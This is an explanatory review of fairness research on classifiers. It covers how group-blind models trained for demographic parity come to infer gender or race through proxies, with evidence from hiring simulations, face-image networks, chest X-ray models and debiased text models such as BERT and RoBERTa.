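Companies often have to consider more than one attribute. Yang, Huang and Chang (2025), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, treat each combination of attributes as a separate group, so two categories of race and two of gender make four groups. The cutoff for each person then shifts by a weighted sum of their probabilities of belonging to each group. Both of the paper's training algorithms first estimate these probabilities. On two standard datasets, about income and reoffending, the algorithms mostly gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than earlier methods, especially when the finished model could not use the attributes. Withholding the attributes hurt performance more on the reoffending data, probably because that dataset is smaller, which makes the probabilities harder to estimate.

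### Hair length and graduate admissions

To illustrate their argument, Lipton and colleagues simulated a hiring problem with 2,000 applicants. The women averaged 5 years of work experience and the men 11. Past hiring depended only on experience, so it had favored men. The data also recorded hair length, which did not affect past hiring but was greater on average among women. They trained a group-blind model with an existing method that limits the correlation between gender and the model's score.

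The model nearly equalized the hiring rates (the women's rate was 105% of the men's) by favoring applicants with long hair. It rejected several women with more than 12 years of experience because their hair was short, though the company would have hired them under its old practice. It also selected some long-haired men with too little experience.

Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would knowingly put hair length in a hiring model, so they repeated the exercise with data on about 9,000 real applicants to a computer science master's program at a large US university. The model used inputs including country of origin, areas of interest and test scores to predict whether faculty reviewers had judged an applicant above the bar. Men and women had been admitted at nearly the same rate, which left nothing to correct, so Lipton and colleagues created a disparity by changing a quarter of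 the admitted women to rejections in the data.

Gender was barely predictable from the inputs (AUC 0.59), but fairness training still changed decisions according to apparent gender. Applicants near the cutoff tended to lose their place if their other inputs made them look male and to gain one if they looked female. Of the 43 people the fair model newly rejected, 5 were women, and all 5 had inputs more typical of men.

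Five people is a small number, and the discrimination was artificial, but the case shows that even a weak signal can change decisions. It also shows that such a signal can do little to close the gap, since the women's admission rate rose only from 71.4% to 77.6% of the men's and the method could not raise it further. Lipton and colleagues used separate cutoffs for men and women to bring the ratio to about 100%, losing less than 1% in accuracy compared with the group-blind model.

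They also point out that developers have an awkward incentive to add inputs that predict the protected attribute and have nothing to do with the outcome, because such inputs can improve a model of this kind. They would not improve an ordinary model. In the example with first names, a perfect clue to the group would have cut the extra mistakes from 20 to 16.

### Color-blind affirmative action

Economists had reached a similar conclusion about college admissions years earlier. Some US colleges wanted to keep admitting students from underrepresented groups but faced legal challenges to the open use of race. These colleges could instead change the weight they gave to other facts about applicants. Chan and Eyster (2003) studied the efficiency of such policies, as did Fryer, Loury and Yuret in *Color-Blind Affirmative Action* (2003).

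In *An Economic Analysis of Color-Blind Affirmative Action*, a later version of the same work, Fryer, Loury and Yuret (2006) describe how colleges respond in the short run, while applicants' traits are fixed. Colleges shift weight from academic traits that predict performance to social traits that serve as proxies for race. The training algorithm in the hair-length result makes the same kind of shift.

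The loss from blindness can be large. Using data on students who had enrolled at several selective colleges and universities, the 2003 version estimates that color-blind affirmative action loses four to five times as much efficiency in the short run as a policy that considers race openly. The 2006 version compares the extra loss from blindness to what colleges would lose by ignoring standardized test scores. Both comparisons come from a small set of selective institutions, so they are weak evidence of how much a lender or an employer would lose.

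The parallel is limited because an admissions officer who gives more weight to an applicant's neighborhood usually knows why, while a developer who adds a parity penalty to a training objective may never find out which inputs the model has started to use as stand-ins for race.

### When the rule has no need to estimate the group

Under this formula, parity adds no reason to estimate the group if the ordinary rule already accepts both groups at the same rate, because λ is then zero and everyone faces the same cutoff. Women and men might have very different hair, for example, but if their qualifications are alike, parity doesn't make hair useful to the model. The same is true if the company tolerates a gap in acceptance rates up to a certain size and the ordinary rule stays within it. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) shows that the ordinary rule is then still the best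 one.

When the inputs reveal little about the group, closing even a small gap can require changing many decisions. In the example with first names, suppose that only 60% of the people with a group 1 name belong to group 1, as do 40% of those with a group 0 name. The ordinary rule now accepts 520 members of group 1 and 480 members of group 0, so the gap is only 4 points. Closing it still requires accepting equal numbers of people with each kind of name, with the same 200 changed decisions and 20 extra mistakes as before. This time, 40 of the 100 people who lose their place belong to group 0. A rule that used the group label could close the gap with 40 changed decisions and 4 extra mistakes.

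| Share of group 1 among people with a group 1 name | Gap under the ordinary rule | Extra mistakes without the label | Extra mistakes with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 16 points | 20 | 16 |
| 60% | 4 points | 20 | 4 |
| 50% | none | 0 | 0 |

A weak clue thus makes the problem smaller but the remedy clumsier. The decisions also don't change until λ is larger, above about 0.125 in the second row compared with 0.03 in the first. When the inputs contain no information about the group, the problem disappears. As Gaucher and colleagues note, any group-blind rule then meets parity, because its decisions can't be related to the group. Lipton and colleagues mistakenly suggest that parity in this case would require accepting everyone or nobody.

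In *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, Hou and Zhang (2024) work out how large λ can get under equal opportunity, an equal error rate rule that requires qualified people in each group to be accepted at the same rate, within a tolerance α. If the model can use the group label, λ stays below a fixed limit however small α becomes. If it can't, λ grows in proportion to 1/α in some populations. A larger λ makes errors in estimating the group more harmful, because the rule multiplies them by λ. In one simulated population, the lowest error rate that any group-blind rule could reach was 21.7% with a tolerance of 20 percentage points and 26.3% with a tolerance of 8 points.

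### Equal error rates

Equal opportunity changes the formula but doesn't remove the estimate of the group. The gap now concerns only qualified people, so a person with input x counts in proportion to η(x), the chance of being one of them. The best group-blind rule accepts when

η(x) · [1 − λ · B(x)] > 1/2

where B(x) has the same form as the earlier bracket, with both the probabilities and the group shares restricted to qualified people:

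B(x) = P(S=1|x, Y=1)/P(S=1, Y=1) − P(S=0|x, Y=1)/P(S=0, Y=1)

If λ · B(x) is 0.08 for one person and −0.08 for another, their cutoffs are 0.5/0.92 ≈ 0.54 and 0.5/1.08 ≈ 0.46. Menon and Williamson had already derived the multiplicative form of this correction. Hou and Zhang say the rule has to infer the group and adjust the cutoff according to how certain that inference is.

If the outcome is easy to predict, so that η(x) is always close to 0 or 1, a model can accept nearly all qualified people in both groups and reject nearly everyone else. It then satisfies equal opportunity without any adjustment, and λ is zero or close to it. Demographic parity requires equal acceptance rates, so when a larger share of men than of women is qualified, as in the earlier hiring example, the model still has to change some decisions that are almost certainly correct. A developer can therefore weaken the incentive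 to estimate the group by collecting better evidence about qualifications under equal opportunity, but not under demographic parity.

### Models that fall short of the best rule

All these theorems describe the best possible rule when η(x) and P(S=1|x) are known exactly. A trained model has to estimate everything from a limited sample, and its training objective usually replaces the acceptance gap with something easier to optimize. Menon and Williamson warn that a good value on such a substitute doesn't guarantee a fair model.

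Lipton and colleagues observed this on five public datasets. They compared an ordinary model, a group-blind model trained for parity, and separate cutoffs for each group, set to match the group-blind model's accuracy. The figures are the protected group's acceptance rate as a percentage of the other group's, so 100% is parity.

| Prediction task (protected attribute) | Ordinary model | Group-blind fair model | Separate cutoffs |
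|---|---|---|---|
| High income (gender) | 31% | 29% | 53% |
| Response to marketing (marital status) | 82% | 102% | 100% |
| Credit card default (gender) | 88% | 85% | 100% |
| Employee attrition (marital status) | 65% | 69% | 100% |
| Customer attrition (marital status) | 49% | 84% | 100% |

Fairness training came close to parity on one dataset and slightly increased the disparity on two. On the credit data it also reduced accuracy from 82% to 74%. The theorem can't be used to tell whether a model this far from the optimum has learned to estimate the group.

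A model can also meet parity by being less accurate. It can accept people at random or ignore every input that differs between groups, and either approach equalizes acceptance rates without any knowledge of the group. The argument that a fair model will estimate the group is therefore weaker when training puts less weight on accuracy.

A model can follow the best rule exactly without containing a separate estimate of anyone's gender. It only has to compute one score, η(x) − λ · b(x), and compare it with 1/2. The simulated hiring model did this with a weighted sum of experience and hair length, and no single number inside it represented "woman". Its decisions also reveal almost nothing about gender, since it approved women and men at nearly the same rate. A model trained only to predict past hiring could have discarded hair length as irrelevant, but training for parity favored keeping it.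 In a deep network, such training could likewise preserve features related to race or gender in the later layers, where a probe might detect them.

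## Image classifiers trained for equal selection rates

The most accurate group-blind rule for demographic parity adjusts each person's cutoff according to an estimate of their group, but a trained network may not follow that rule. Lohaus and colleagues studied networks that classify photographs of faces. The networks had labels for gender or another protected attribute during training, but only the picture when making a decision. Their study is the most direct test so far of whether training for parity makes a network better at telling groups apart.

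### How the penalty changes a network

Their main example is a network that judges whether the person in a photograph is attractive. The labels in the training data call women attractive more often than men, and an ordinary network reproduces the difference. For each photograph, the network computes a raw score f, which the function σ(f) = 1/(1 + exp(−f)) converts to a number between 0 and 1. If A_W and A_M are the average converted scores of women and men, the penalty introduced earlier is

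R = (A_W − A_M)²

Training minimizes the ordinary prediction loss plus λR. Each small step follows the gradient, which measures how much this total would change if each score changed slightly.

Suppose that 100 women have an average score of 0.6 and 100 men have an average of 0.4. Raising one woman's score by a tiny amount increases the penalty R by 2 × 0.2/100 = 0.004 times that amount, and raising one man's score reduces R by the same amount. The penalty therefore pushes every woman's score down and every man's score up, regardless of what their photographs show. The conversion weakens the push on raw scores when the converted score is near 0 or 1, so borderline decisions move most. At a converted score of 0.95, the push is about a fifth as strong as at 0.5.

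Training can't change the scores directly, however. It changes weights that all photographs share. The last step of the network computes f = w·z + b, where z is the last-layer representation, and the gradient of the penalty with respect to the weights w is

2(A_W − A_M) · (z̄_W − z̄_M)

Here z̄_W and z̄_M are the averages of σ(1 − σ)·z over the women's and the men's photographs. If these averages are equal, the gradient is zero, so the penalty can change w only if the representations of women and men differ in some way. In earlier layers, the penalty favors features that let the network lower women's scores while raising those of men with otherwise similar photographs. A large network could do this on the training photographs by memorizing individuals, but doing it on new faces requires telling women from men by something visible.

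The network could also narrow the gap by ignoring features that differ between the groups. If it had been treating makeup as a sign of attractiveness, giving makeup less weight would lower women's average score without making the network better at recognizing gender. But this change would increase the prediction loss if makeup helps predict the labels. The gradient therefore gives a reason to expect the network to get better at recognizing gender, but doesn't guarantee it.

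Massaging, the relabeling method, creates a similar pressure by changing the labels. Here it marks some high-scoring "unattractive" men as attractive and some low-scoring "attractive" women as unattractive. In this method, λ controls how many labels change, up to the point where men and women have the same share of positive labels.

For a single photograph, the gradient of the usual prediction loss with respect to f is σ(f) − y, where y is the label. If a man with a score of 0.45 has his label changed from 0 to 1, the gradient goes from 0.45 to −0.55, so training raises his score instead of lowering it. If a woman with a score of 0.55 has her label changed from 1 to 0, the gradient goes from −0.45 to 0.55, and training lowers her score instead of raising it. Two borderline photographs that the ordinary classifier scored as almost equally attractive get opposite labels because of gender. A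 new network can reproduce this pattern on other photographs only by using gender or features related to it.

### Gender becomes easier to read

Most of the experiments used CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs with yes-or-no labels such as "smiling" and "young". Lohaus and colleagues chose nine labels and paired each one, as the label to predict, with each of the others as the protected attribute, which gave 72 pairs. Some pairs, such as those with bangs as the protected attribute, have little social meaning, but they help show whether the effect is specific to gender.

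For each pair, they trained a standard image network, ResNet50, at twelve penalty strengths (λ) from 0 to 30. They then froze each network and trained a linear probe to predict the protected attribute from the 2,048 numbers in its last layer. The networks with λ = 0 received no fairness training, so they are the right control.

They measured the trend for each pair with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if probe accuracy always rises as the penalty gets stronger, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if there is no trend. The trend was positive in 71 of the 72 pairs and statistically significant in 62. The one negative trend could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). When the network predicted attractiveness and gender was the protected attribute, the probe's accuracy on gender rose by more than 8 points, to 98%. Across all pairs, the largest increase over the ordinary network ranged from about 2 to 25 points.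 These figures use only the network with the highest probe accuracy for each pair, so they somewhat overstate the typical effect.

The results were similar on FairFace, a set of about 108,000 photographs labeled by gender, race and age. All eight trends were positive. The largest gains in probe accuracy were 8 to 10 points for gender and 3 to 6 points for race (grouped as White or non-White), depending on the task.

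Massaging gave less consistent results than the squared penalty. With a smaller network, MobileNetV3-Small, probe accuracy tended to rise with more relabeling in 20 of 24 pairs, but it clearly fell in one. The squared penalty gave a positive trend in 38 of 40 pairs with the same network.

The theory of the best rule doesn't explain every increase. For some tasks with smiling as the protected attribute, the ordinary network was already close to parity, so estimating who was smiling would have done little to improve the best rule. The probe's accuracy on smiling rose substantially anyway. The increases also tended to be smaller where the ordinary network was very unfair, possibly because such a network already separates the groups well, which leaves less room for the probe's accuracy to rise.

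A very strong penalty can make a network give almost everyone the same answer, which produces parity but leaves the network nearly useless. The analysis also excluded any network whose accuracy gain over a constant answer was less than a quarter of the ordinary network's gain. The trends therefore describe only fairness training that preserves some ability to do the task.

### A network with an explicit gender estimate

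A probe can't show whether a network uses gender in its decisions. To study use, Lohaus and colleagues built a second kind of model that uses gender by design. It has two outputs, or heads, that share the same last-layer representation. One head, f, predicts attractiveness, and the other, g, predicts gender, with values close to 0 for women and 1 for men. The final score combines them:

F = f + a₁g + a₂

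The model labels a photograph "attractive" when F is above zero. With a₁ = 1 and a₂ = −0.6, a woman needs a raw attractiveness score above 0.6 and a man needs one above −0.4, which are about 0.65 and 0.40 in converted scores. The developer chooses a₁ and a₂ by trying many combinations on photographs held out from training and keeping the most accurate one that meets the desired limit on unfairness.

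Each head is a weighted sum of the same numbers, so the two can merge into one:

F = (w_f + a₁w_g)·z + constant

The merged network has the same architecture as an ordinary classifier, so someone who inspected only the architecture would not see that the developer had built a separate gender output and then merged it into the weights.

Compared with an ordinary network, this design cut the gap between men's and women's selection rates by at least 80% on all eight tasks with gender as the protected attribute. Massaging achieved that reduction on four of the tasks, and the penalty on only one. On the attractiveness task, the merged model was 77.0% accurate after the gap was reduced, compared with 77.2% for separate cutoffs based on each person's true gender label. Estimating gender instead of using the true labels lowered accuracy only slightly because the network could recognize gender in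 about 98% of the photographs.

*OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024) later turned the method into a general toolkit. Chris Russell coauthored both papers. The original model enforced only demographic parity, but the toolkit can also enforce other rules, such as equal error rates. *OxonFair* shows that the gender head's outputs on CelebA form two separate peaks, so adding a multiple of such an output is nearly the same as using one cutoff for women and another for men. This confirms that the explicit design works, but it doesn't test whether ordinary fairness training leads to the same solution.

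### Imitating fair and unfair networks

To make that comparison, Lohaus and colleagues took networks trained with the penalty and looked for values of a₁ and a₂ that would make the two-headed model reproduce each network's decisions. Two networks trained the same way from different random starting weights also disagree about some photographs, so the researchers used that disagreement as the baseline. On attractiveness, the two-headed model matched the fair network about as well as a retrained copy did, at every penalty strength.

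They also reversed the procedure by subtracting a multiple of the gender estimate from the fair network's score and adding a constant. This reproduced the decisions of an ordinary, unfair network about as accurately as retraining that network would have. In this task, the difference between the fair and unfair networks behaves much like an adjustment for perceived gender. The match was weaker in some other cases, including some networks that predicted whether a person was young.

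This evidence concerns the network's decisions, however. Like the simulated hiring model, a fair network might reach them by combining features related to gender, without estimating gender separately. The result could be much the same for the people it judges.

### Changing a person's perceived gender

Lohaus and colleagues also used the two-headed model to measure how many decisions would change if the network perceived each person as the other gender. After fitting the model to a fair network, they replaced each person's gender score g with the median score of the other group and left the attractiveness score f unchanged. With the values above, a woman with f = 0.2 has a total score of 0.2 + 0 − 0.6 = −0.4. Replacing her gender score with a typical man's gives 0.2 + 1 − 0.6 = 0.6, which changes her classification to "attractive".

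For the fairest networks in the attractiveness task, up to 30% of decisions changed. Retraining a network from a different random start changed only about 7%, so randomness alone can't explain the result. With massaging and the smaller network, up to 35% of decisions changed. More decisions changed as the selection rates became more equal, as one would expect if the networks were closing the gap by treating men and women differently.

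However, the replacement happened inside the two-headed imitation, not the fair network itself, so it only shows how a model with nearly the same decisions would respond. A more direct test would alter the gender information in the fair network's own representation and count how many answers changed. Random variation between networks also makes it hard to say that any particular person got a different answer because of gender, even when the pattern across thousands of people is clear.

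The test was inconclusive for a network that predicted smiling. The penalty had reduced the difference in selection rates only from about 15 to 10 percentage points, and replacing the gender scores changed hardly more decisions than retraining did. Fairness training on this task had raised the probe's accuracy on gender by up to 18 points, but there was little evidence that the network was using gender more.

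### Limits of the face experiments

Gender is unusually easy to recognize in photographs of celebrities. A lender that has only income and payment history may have much weaker clues to gender. The earlier admissions example showed that when clues are weak, fairness training can change decisions by apparent gender without closing much of the gap. CelebA's attractiveness labels also record the annotators' opinions, so they are a poor guide to the size of the effect for an outcome like loan repayment.

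The probes examined only the last layer, so these experiments would miss a network that separates the groups in an earlier layer and then combines them again, or the reverse. Lohaus and colleagues also limit their conclusion to some fairness methods on some datasets. They expect different results from methods that train a representation to contain no information about the group, at least in the final layer. Such methods are meant to make any later classifier fair, while the penalty and massaging constrain only one classifier's decisions.

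### When fairer medical models encode groups less

Later studies of medical images often find that fairer models contain less readable group information. None of the studies below repeats the original experiment, which increased a parity penalty step by step. Most use a different fairness rule or a method that targets the representation directly.

The largest of these studies, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays, using six training methods, four diagnostic tasks and four ways of grouping patients by age, race and sex. It judged fairness by equal error rates, comparing how often the networks missed disease in each group. Networks whose representations revealed more about patients' group membership tended to have larger gaps between groups. The correlation was 0.81 for age when diagnosing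 an enlarged heart, 0.71 for race when diagnosing fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex when diagnosing a collapsed lung.

This is the opposite of the pattern on CelebA, but the different fairness rule may explain much of the contrast. If a disease is more common in older patients and a network uses signs of age as evidence of disease, it will tend to miss more of the young patients who have it. Relying less on age can narrow that gap. Under demographic parity, a network that doesn't use age as evidence of disease may still have to compensate for real differences in how often the disease occurs, and information about the patient's age helps it do so accurately. The X-ray result is also a correlation between networks with different training settings, so it doesn't show by itself that reducing the group information caused the smaller gaps.

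A network's fairness tended to carry over better to other hospitals when its representation contained less group information. Yang and colleagues tested networks on X-rays from five outside collections. On average, the gaps between groups there were smaller when they chose the network from which group membership was hardest to infer than when they chose the one with the smallest gap on the original data. A network that adjusts its decisions to the groups at one hospital may not suit another with a different mix of patients or diseases.

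In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) trained one network on ordinary chest X-rays and another on copies randomly rotated, stretched, shrunk or bent with a fisheye effect. Probes recovered less information about race, age and sex from the network trained on distorted images. The average gap in error rates also fell, from 20.8 to 17.9 percentage points between age groups, from 5.5 to 5.2 between racial groups and from 2.7 to 2.1 between the sexes. The uncertainty ranges overlapped widely, and gaps on some other measures grew, so the evidence that fairness improved is modest at best.

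Unlike the parity penalty, their method never uses group labels, so it can't push women's and men's scores in opposite directions and creates no direct pressure to tell the groups apart. But changing the images doesn't always reduce group information. Sutariya and Petersen found that a common contrast adjustment had no notable effect on how easily probes could recover race from X-ray networks.

### Parity without a more readable group

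A network can also come close to demographic parity while its last layer contains much less information about the group. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, trained X-ray models so that the representations of women and men would have nearly the same distribution. To make the problem harder, they had removed half of the women with the disease from the data. For edema, or fluid in the lungs, the difference in selection rates fell from 15 percentage points to 1, and the best probe's AUC for sex fell from 0.98 to 0.62. Diagnostic AUC fell only from 0.84 to 0.83, but the gap between the sexes in how often a positive prediction was correct doubled from 8 to 16 points.

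Some studies instead edit the representation after training. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) used concept erasure, which edits a representation so that a chosen class of probes can no longer recover an attribute. The study removed sex, race and age together from X-ray representations produced by BiomedCLIP, a biomedical model, and RAD-DINO, a radiology model, then trained classifiers on the edited representations. An ordinary classifier was more likely to call a sick patient healthy if the patient was under 40 than if the patient was in the largest age group. Erasure reduced this difference for both models.

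| Change to the model | Attribute | Probe AUC, before and after | Fairness gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched representations, edema | Sex | 0.98 → 0.62 | Selection rates: 15 → 1 points |
| Matched representations, enlarged heart | Sex | 0.98 → 0.64 | Selection rates: 13 → 1 points |
| Erasure, BiomedCLIP | Age | 0.82 → 0.56 | Missed illness under 40: 17 → 5 points |
| Erasure, RAD-DINO | Age | 0.85 → 0.69 | Missed illness under 40: 14 → 10 points |

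The probe scores in the last two rows come from a nonlinear probe. This kind of erasure targets only linear probes. For sex in RAD-DINO, it lowered a linear probe's AUC from 0.998 to 0.683, but a nonlinear probe still reached 0.994.

*FairSplit* (2026) found the same contrast after dividing image representations from CLIP, a general-purpose model trained on images and text, into a "fair" part and a part meant to hold the protected attribute. A linear probe identified the group from the fair part with only 50% to 64% accuracy, averaged over the groups, but a nonlinear probe could still recover it. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) tested a method that replaces the 100 of a representation's 512 numbers that are most closely tied to race, gender or age. Even a linear probe's accuracy fell by less than 1%, which suggests that the remaining numbers carried much of the same information.

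Even a low score from a strong probe on the last layer doesn't prove that a network doesn't use group membership. Parikh and colleagues point out that if a disease looks different in women and men, making their representations match can require the network to treat similar patients of different sexes differently. Its earlier layers then have to distinguish women from men, even if the last layer no longer reveals a patient's sex.

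## Debiased text models in which gender becomes easier or harder to read

Fairness training has mixed effects on text models too. Four studies compared models with and without debiasing, all using compression to measure how easily gender could be read. Removing or swapping gendered words in the training text made gender harder to read, though swapping had much less effect when developers added it late. Methods that kept the words but changed how often each example appeared, or how much it counted, gave mixed results. The clearest increase in how easily gender could be read came from a shortcut unrelated to gender.

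### How a weak model steers a stronger one

The word-overlap shortcut that Mendelson and Belinkov studied in BERT fails on pairs such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor", which share all their words even though the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. The hard test in their study contains only such pairs.

To discourage the shortcut, a developer trains a second network, the bias model, and deliberately keeps it weak. It may be very small, for instance, so that it learns little beyond shortcuts. Its predictions then show which training examples the shortcut can solve, and the main model's training gives those examples less weight. In the method with the largest effect, the main model's loss on each example is

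−(1 − p_b)^γ · log p_m

where p_b and p_m are the probabilities that the bias model and the main model give to the correct answer, and γ sets the strength of the debiasing.

Suppose that 100 training pairs overlap completely and that the second sentence follows in 90 of them. The bias model uses only the overlap, so it gives "follows" a probability of 0.9 for each pair. With γ = 1, the 90 easy pairs have a total weight of 90 × 0.1 = 9 and the 10 hard pairs have a total weight of 10 × 0.9 = 9, so overlap no longer predicts the answer. With γ = 2, the totals are 90 × 0.01 = 0.9 and 10 × 0.81 = 8.1. Overlap is now strong evidence that the second sentence does not follow, so the main model can lower its loss by detecting overlap. Mendelson and Belinkov did not test this explanation, but it fits their finding that compression rose steadily as they increased γ from 1 to 4.

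The model with ordinary training got 38.9% of the hard pairs right, and its compression for word overlap was 3.2. The debiased model with the highest compression, 4.9, got 74.0% right. Other properties of the sentences, such as tense, became only slightly easier to read, so a general increase in accessibility doesn't fully explain the change for word overlap. Across debiasing methods, models that did better on hard tests tended to have higher compression in six of the seven combinations of dataset and shortcut. But each of those correlations covers only six to eight models, and they range from 0.29 to 0.76. The hard test also doesn't show whether a model ignores overlap or has learned to use it in reverse, because the shortcut gives the wrong answer on every pair.

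A model can resist the shortcut without making it easier to read. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, found that three methods based on a bias model raised the compression of word overlap from 3.29 to between 3.68 and 4.34. A fourth method acts on the model's representations. It pulls together examples that have the same answer but different shortcut features, and pushes apart examples that share those features but have different answers. This method lowered compression to 2.79 and raised accuracy on a broader version of the hard test from 61.2% to 68.3%, slightly more than any of the other three did.

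Mendelson and Belinkov call the possibility of a similar effect for social bias alarming, but note that they studied only dataset shortcuts. The argument about weights would apply to gender if a developer used a bias model that predicted people's occupations from their gender. Most work on gender bias in text changes the training examples instead, which can create different incentives.

### Balancing biographies and removing gendered words

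In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) trained RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, to predict people's occupations from short biographies. They then trained a linear probe to predict each person's gender from the representation that the model passes to its final layer.

They compared ordinary training with three ways of changing the data. About 15% of the software engineers in the original data are women, so a sample of 100 would have 15 women and 85 men. Subsampling discards 70 of the men, leaving 15 of each. Oversampling keeps all the men and repeats the women's biographies until there are 85 of each, so each woman's biography appears five or six times. Word removal, or scrubbing, keeps the same number of women and men but deletes first names and words such as "she", "husband" and "Mrs".

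The compression of gender was 10.12 in the pretrained model. After the model was trained to predict occupations, it was 4.12 with ordinary training, 8.52 with oversampling, 3.57 with subsampling and 1.70 with word removal. Ordinary training lost much of the readable gender information that the pretrained model had, and oversampling kept most of it. So although the score with oversampling was about twice that with ordinary training, there is no evidence here that oversampling taught the model a new way to recognize gender. The small drop from ordinary training to subsampling was not statistically significant, since scores varied considerably between training runs.

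A RoBERTa network with random weights scored 5.61, also higher than the ordinary trained model. Biographies are full of words like "he" and "she", and some trace of them reaches the final representation even in an untrained network. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar likewise found that training BERT and RoBERTa to predict occupations sharply reduced the compression of gender, often to below the level of a random network.

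Subsampling nevertheless improved fairness the most, so the model from which gender was hardest to read was not the fairest. Orgad and colleagues compared the shares of women and men that the model classified correctly in each occupation. Averaged over the 28 occupations, the gap was 8.5 percentage points with ordinary training, 7.7 with oversampling, 7.2 with word removal and 5.7 with subsampling. Subsampling also left overall accuracy unchanged at 86.1%.

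### Bias that returns when the final layer changes

A model can make fairer decisions even if its representations stay the same, because the final layer may stop using gender. Orgad and colleagues showed this by freezing the pretrained RoBERTa and training only a final layer. With the original data, the gender gaps followed stereotypes closely, with a correlation of 0.84 between an occupation's gap and its share of women. With subsampled data, the correlation was 0.16. Gender was equally easy to read from the representations in both cases because they were identical.

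They call such debiasing superficial because a new final layer can undo it. To test how well each method held up, they froze all but the final layer of the trained models and retrained that layer on the original, unbalanced biographies.

| Original training data | Gender compression | Average gap in points, before → after retraining | Correlation of gap with share of women, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
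| Unchanged | 4.12 | 8.5 → 8.9 | 0.76 → 0.78 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 7.7 → 9.3 | 0.73 → 0.81 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 5.7 → 7.7 | 0.32 → 0.70 |
| Gendered words removed | 1.70 | 7.2 → 7.1 | 0.70 → 0.71 |

After retraining, most of the improvement from subsampling disappeared. The oversampled model, which had the highest compression, had larger gaps than the model that had received no debiasing. The model trained without gendered words barely changed. Compression explained about 5% of the variation between models in the average gap before retraining and 45% afterwards.

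Compression was thus a poor measure of a model's current fairness, but it better predicted how fair the model would remain. This matters when a company downloads a debiased model and trains a new final layer on its own records. If those records reflect past discrimination and gender is still easy to read from the representations, the new layer can learn to use gender.

### What word removal leaves behind

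Word removal gave the lowest compression, but a probe still identified gender correctly for 68.8% of the biographies, compared with 90.7% for the original text. Part of that drop may come from the missing words rather than from a change in how the model handles gender.

To find the remaining clues to gender, Orgad and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words left in the biographies. Words such as "children" and "families" pointed to women, while "software" and "sports" pointed to men. Many of these clues reflect occupations, but words also pointed to gender within a single occupation. Among nurses, "midwife" suggested a woman and "emergency" suggested a man.

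Text written by current chatbots contains similar clues. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) tested German résumés generated by ChatGPT, Gemini and Qwen 3, after anonymizing them and making their wording gender-neutral. Simple classifiers based on word frequencies still predicted gender well from the ChatGPT and Gemini résumés and moderately well from the Qwen 3 résumés.

These leftover clues help explain why subsampling made occupation predictions fairer than word removal did. If most of the engineers in the training data are men, a model can still learn to associate male-sounding wording with engineering after the word "he" is removed. Subsampling leaves the wording unchanged but gives each occupation equal numbers of men and women, which makes male-sounding wording much less useful for predicting a person's occupation.

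### Swapping genders in the training text

Developers can also add a copy of each relevant sentence with the genders reversed, so that every "he" in a given context has a matching "she". Orgad and colleagues tested this on coreference resolution, the task of working out which words refer to the same person. In "The physician hired the secretary because she was busy", a biased model is more likely to link "she" to the secretary, whatever the sentence means.

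In this task, their probe instead used the representation of an occupation word, with the pronoun hidden, to predict whether the occupation is stereotypically male or female. A high score therefore means the model's representation of "physician" or "secretary" carries a gender stereotype. It is weak evidence about whether the model can infer a real person's gender.

On this task, ordinary training made the stereotype easier to read, raising compression from 0.96 in the pretrained model to 1.98. (A score below 1 means the probe's predictions were worse than uniform guessing.) Men appear more often in the training text and are more likely to be mentioned by their profession, so associating occupations with gender probably helps a model resolve pronouns. Swapped data lowered compression to 1.50 and cut the performance gap between sentences that match stereotypes and sentences that contradict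 them from 6.6 to 2.3 points. After the researchers retrained the upper part of the model on the original data, the gap was 3.7 points, versus 6.1 for a model that had never seen swapped data. Replacing names with placeholders slightly raised compression, to 2.07, and did not significantly change the gap.

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar studied general-purpose models before any task-specific training. They tested swapped data, dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), small add-on modules trained on swapped data, and a projection method. Their probe predicted people's gender from biographies.

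The timing of debiasing made a large difference to how BERT-large represented gender. The compression of gender in the final layer was 23.08 without debiasing, 11.98 when training used swapped data from the start, and 20.34 when the swapped data came only afterwards. The much larger change in the early version's representations was not visible in its outputs. On a benchmark that scores how neutrally a model fills in gendered words, where 100 is ideal, the original model scored 58.7, the early version 84.3 and the late version 84.6.

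Other evaluations of late debiasing can miss the same difference. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) continued training BERT models on gender-balanced text and brought a bias score for word pairs such as "he" and "she" close to zero. The models' predictions became more balanced, but gender could still be about as readable as before.

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar write in their abstract that debiasing sometimes increases the bias encoded in a model's representations. In the example they give figures for, the increase is small. Added dropout raised compression in BERT-base by about 5%, from 23.47 to 24.63. In BERT-large, dropout used from the start lowered it. Scores can also vary by much more than 5% between training runs. In the occupation study, the standard deviation was about 30% of the average for models with ordinary training. That study used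 a different model and setup, but the comparison suggests that a single 5% rise is weak evidence that dropout makes gender easier to read.

### What separates the methods

Compression scores can make small differences look large when gender is already very easy to read. Dividing 1 by the score gives the average number of bits needed to send one person's gender label using the representation, and fewer bits mean that gender is easier to read. Without the representation, each label takes 1 bit.

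| Debiasing method | What the probe reads | Bits per label, without → with debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| Bias model (Mendelson and Belinkov) | Word overlap | 0.31 → 0.20 |
| Separating shortcut features (Lyu and colleagues) | Word overlap | 0.30 → 0.36 |
| Oversampling (Orgad and colleagues) | Person's gender | 0.24 → 0.12 |
| Subsampling (Orgad and colleagues) | Person's gender | 0.24 → 0.28 |
| Word removal (Orgad and colleagues) | Person's gender | 0.24 → 0.59 |
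| Swapped genders (Orgad and colleagues) | Occupation's stereotype | 0.51 → 0.67 |
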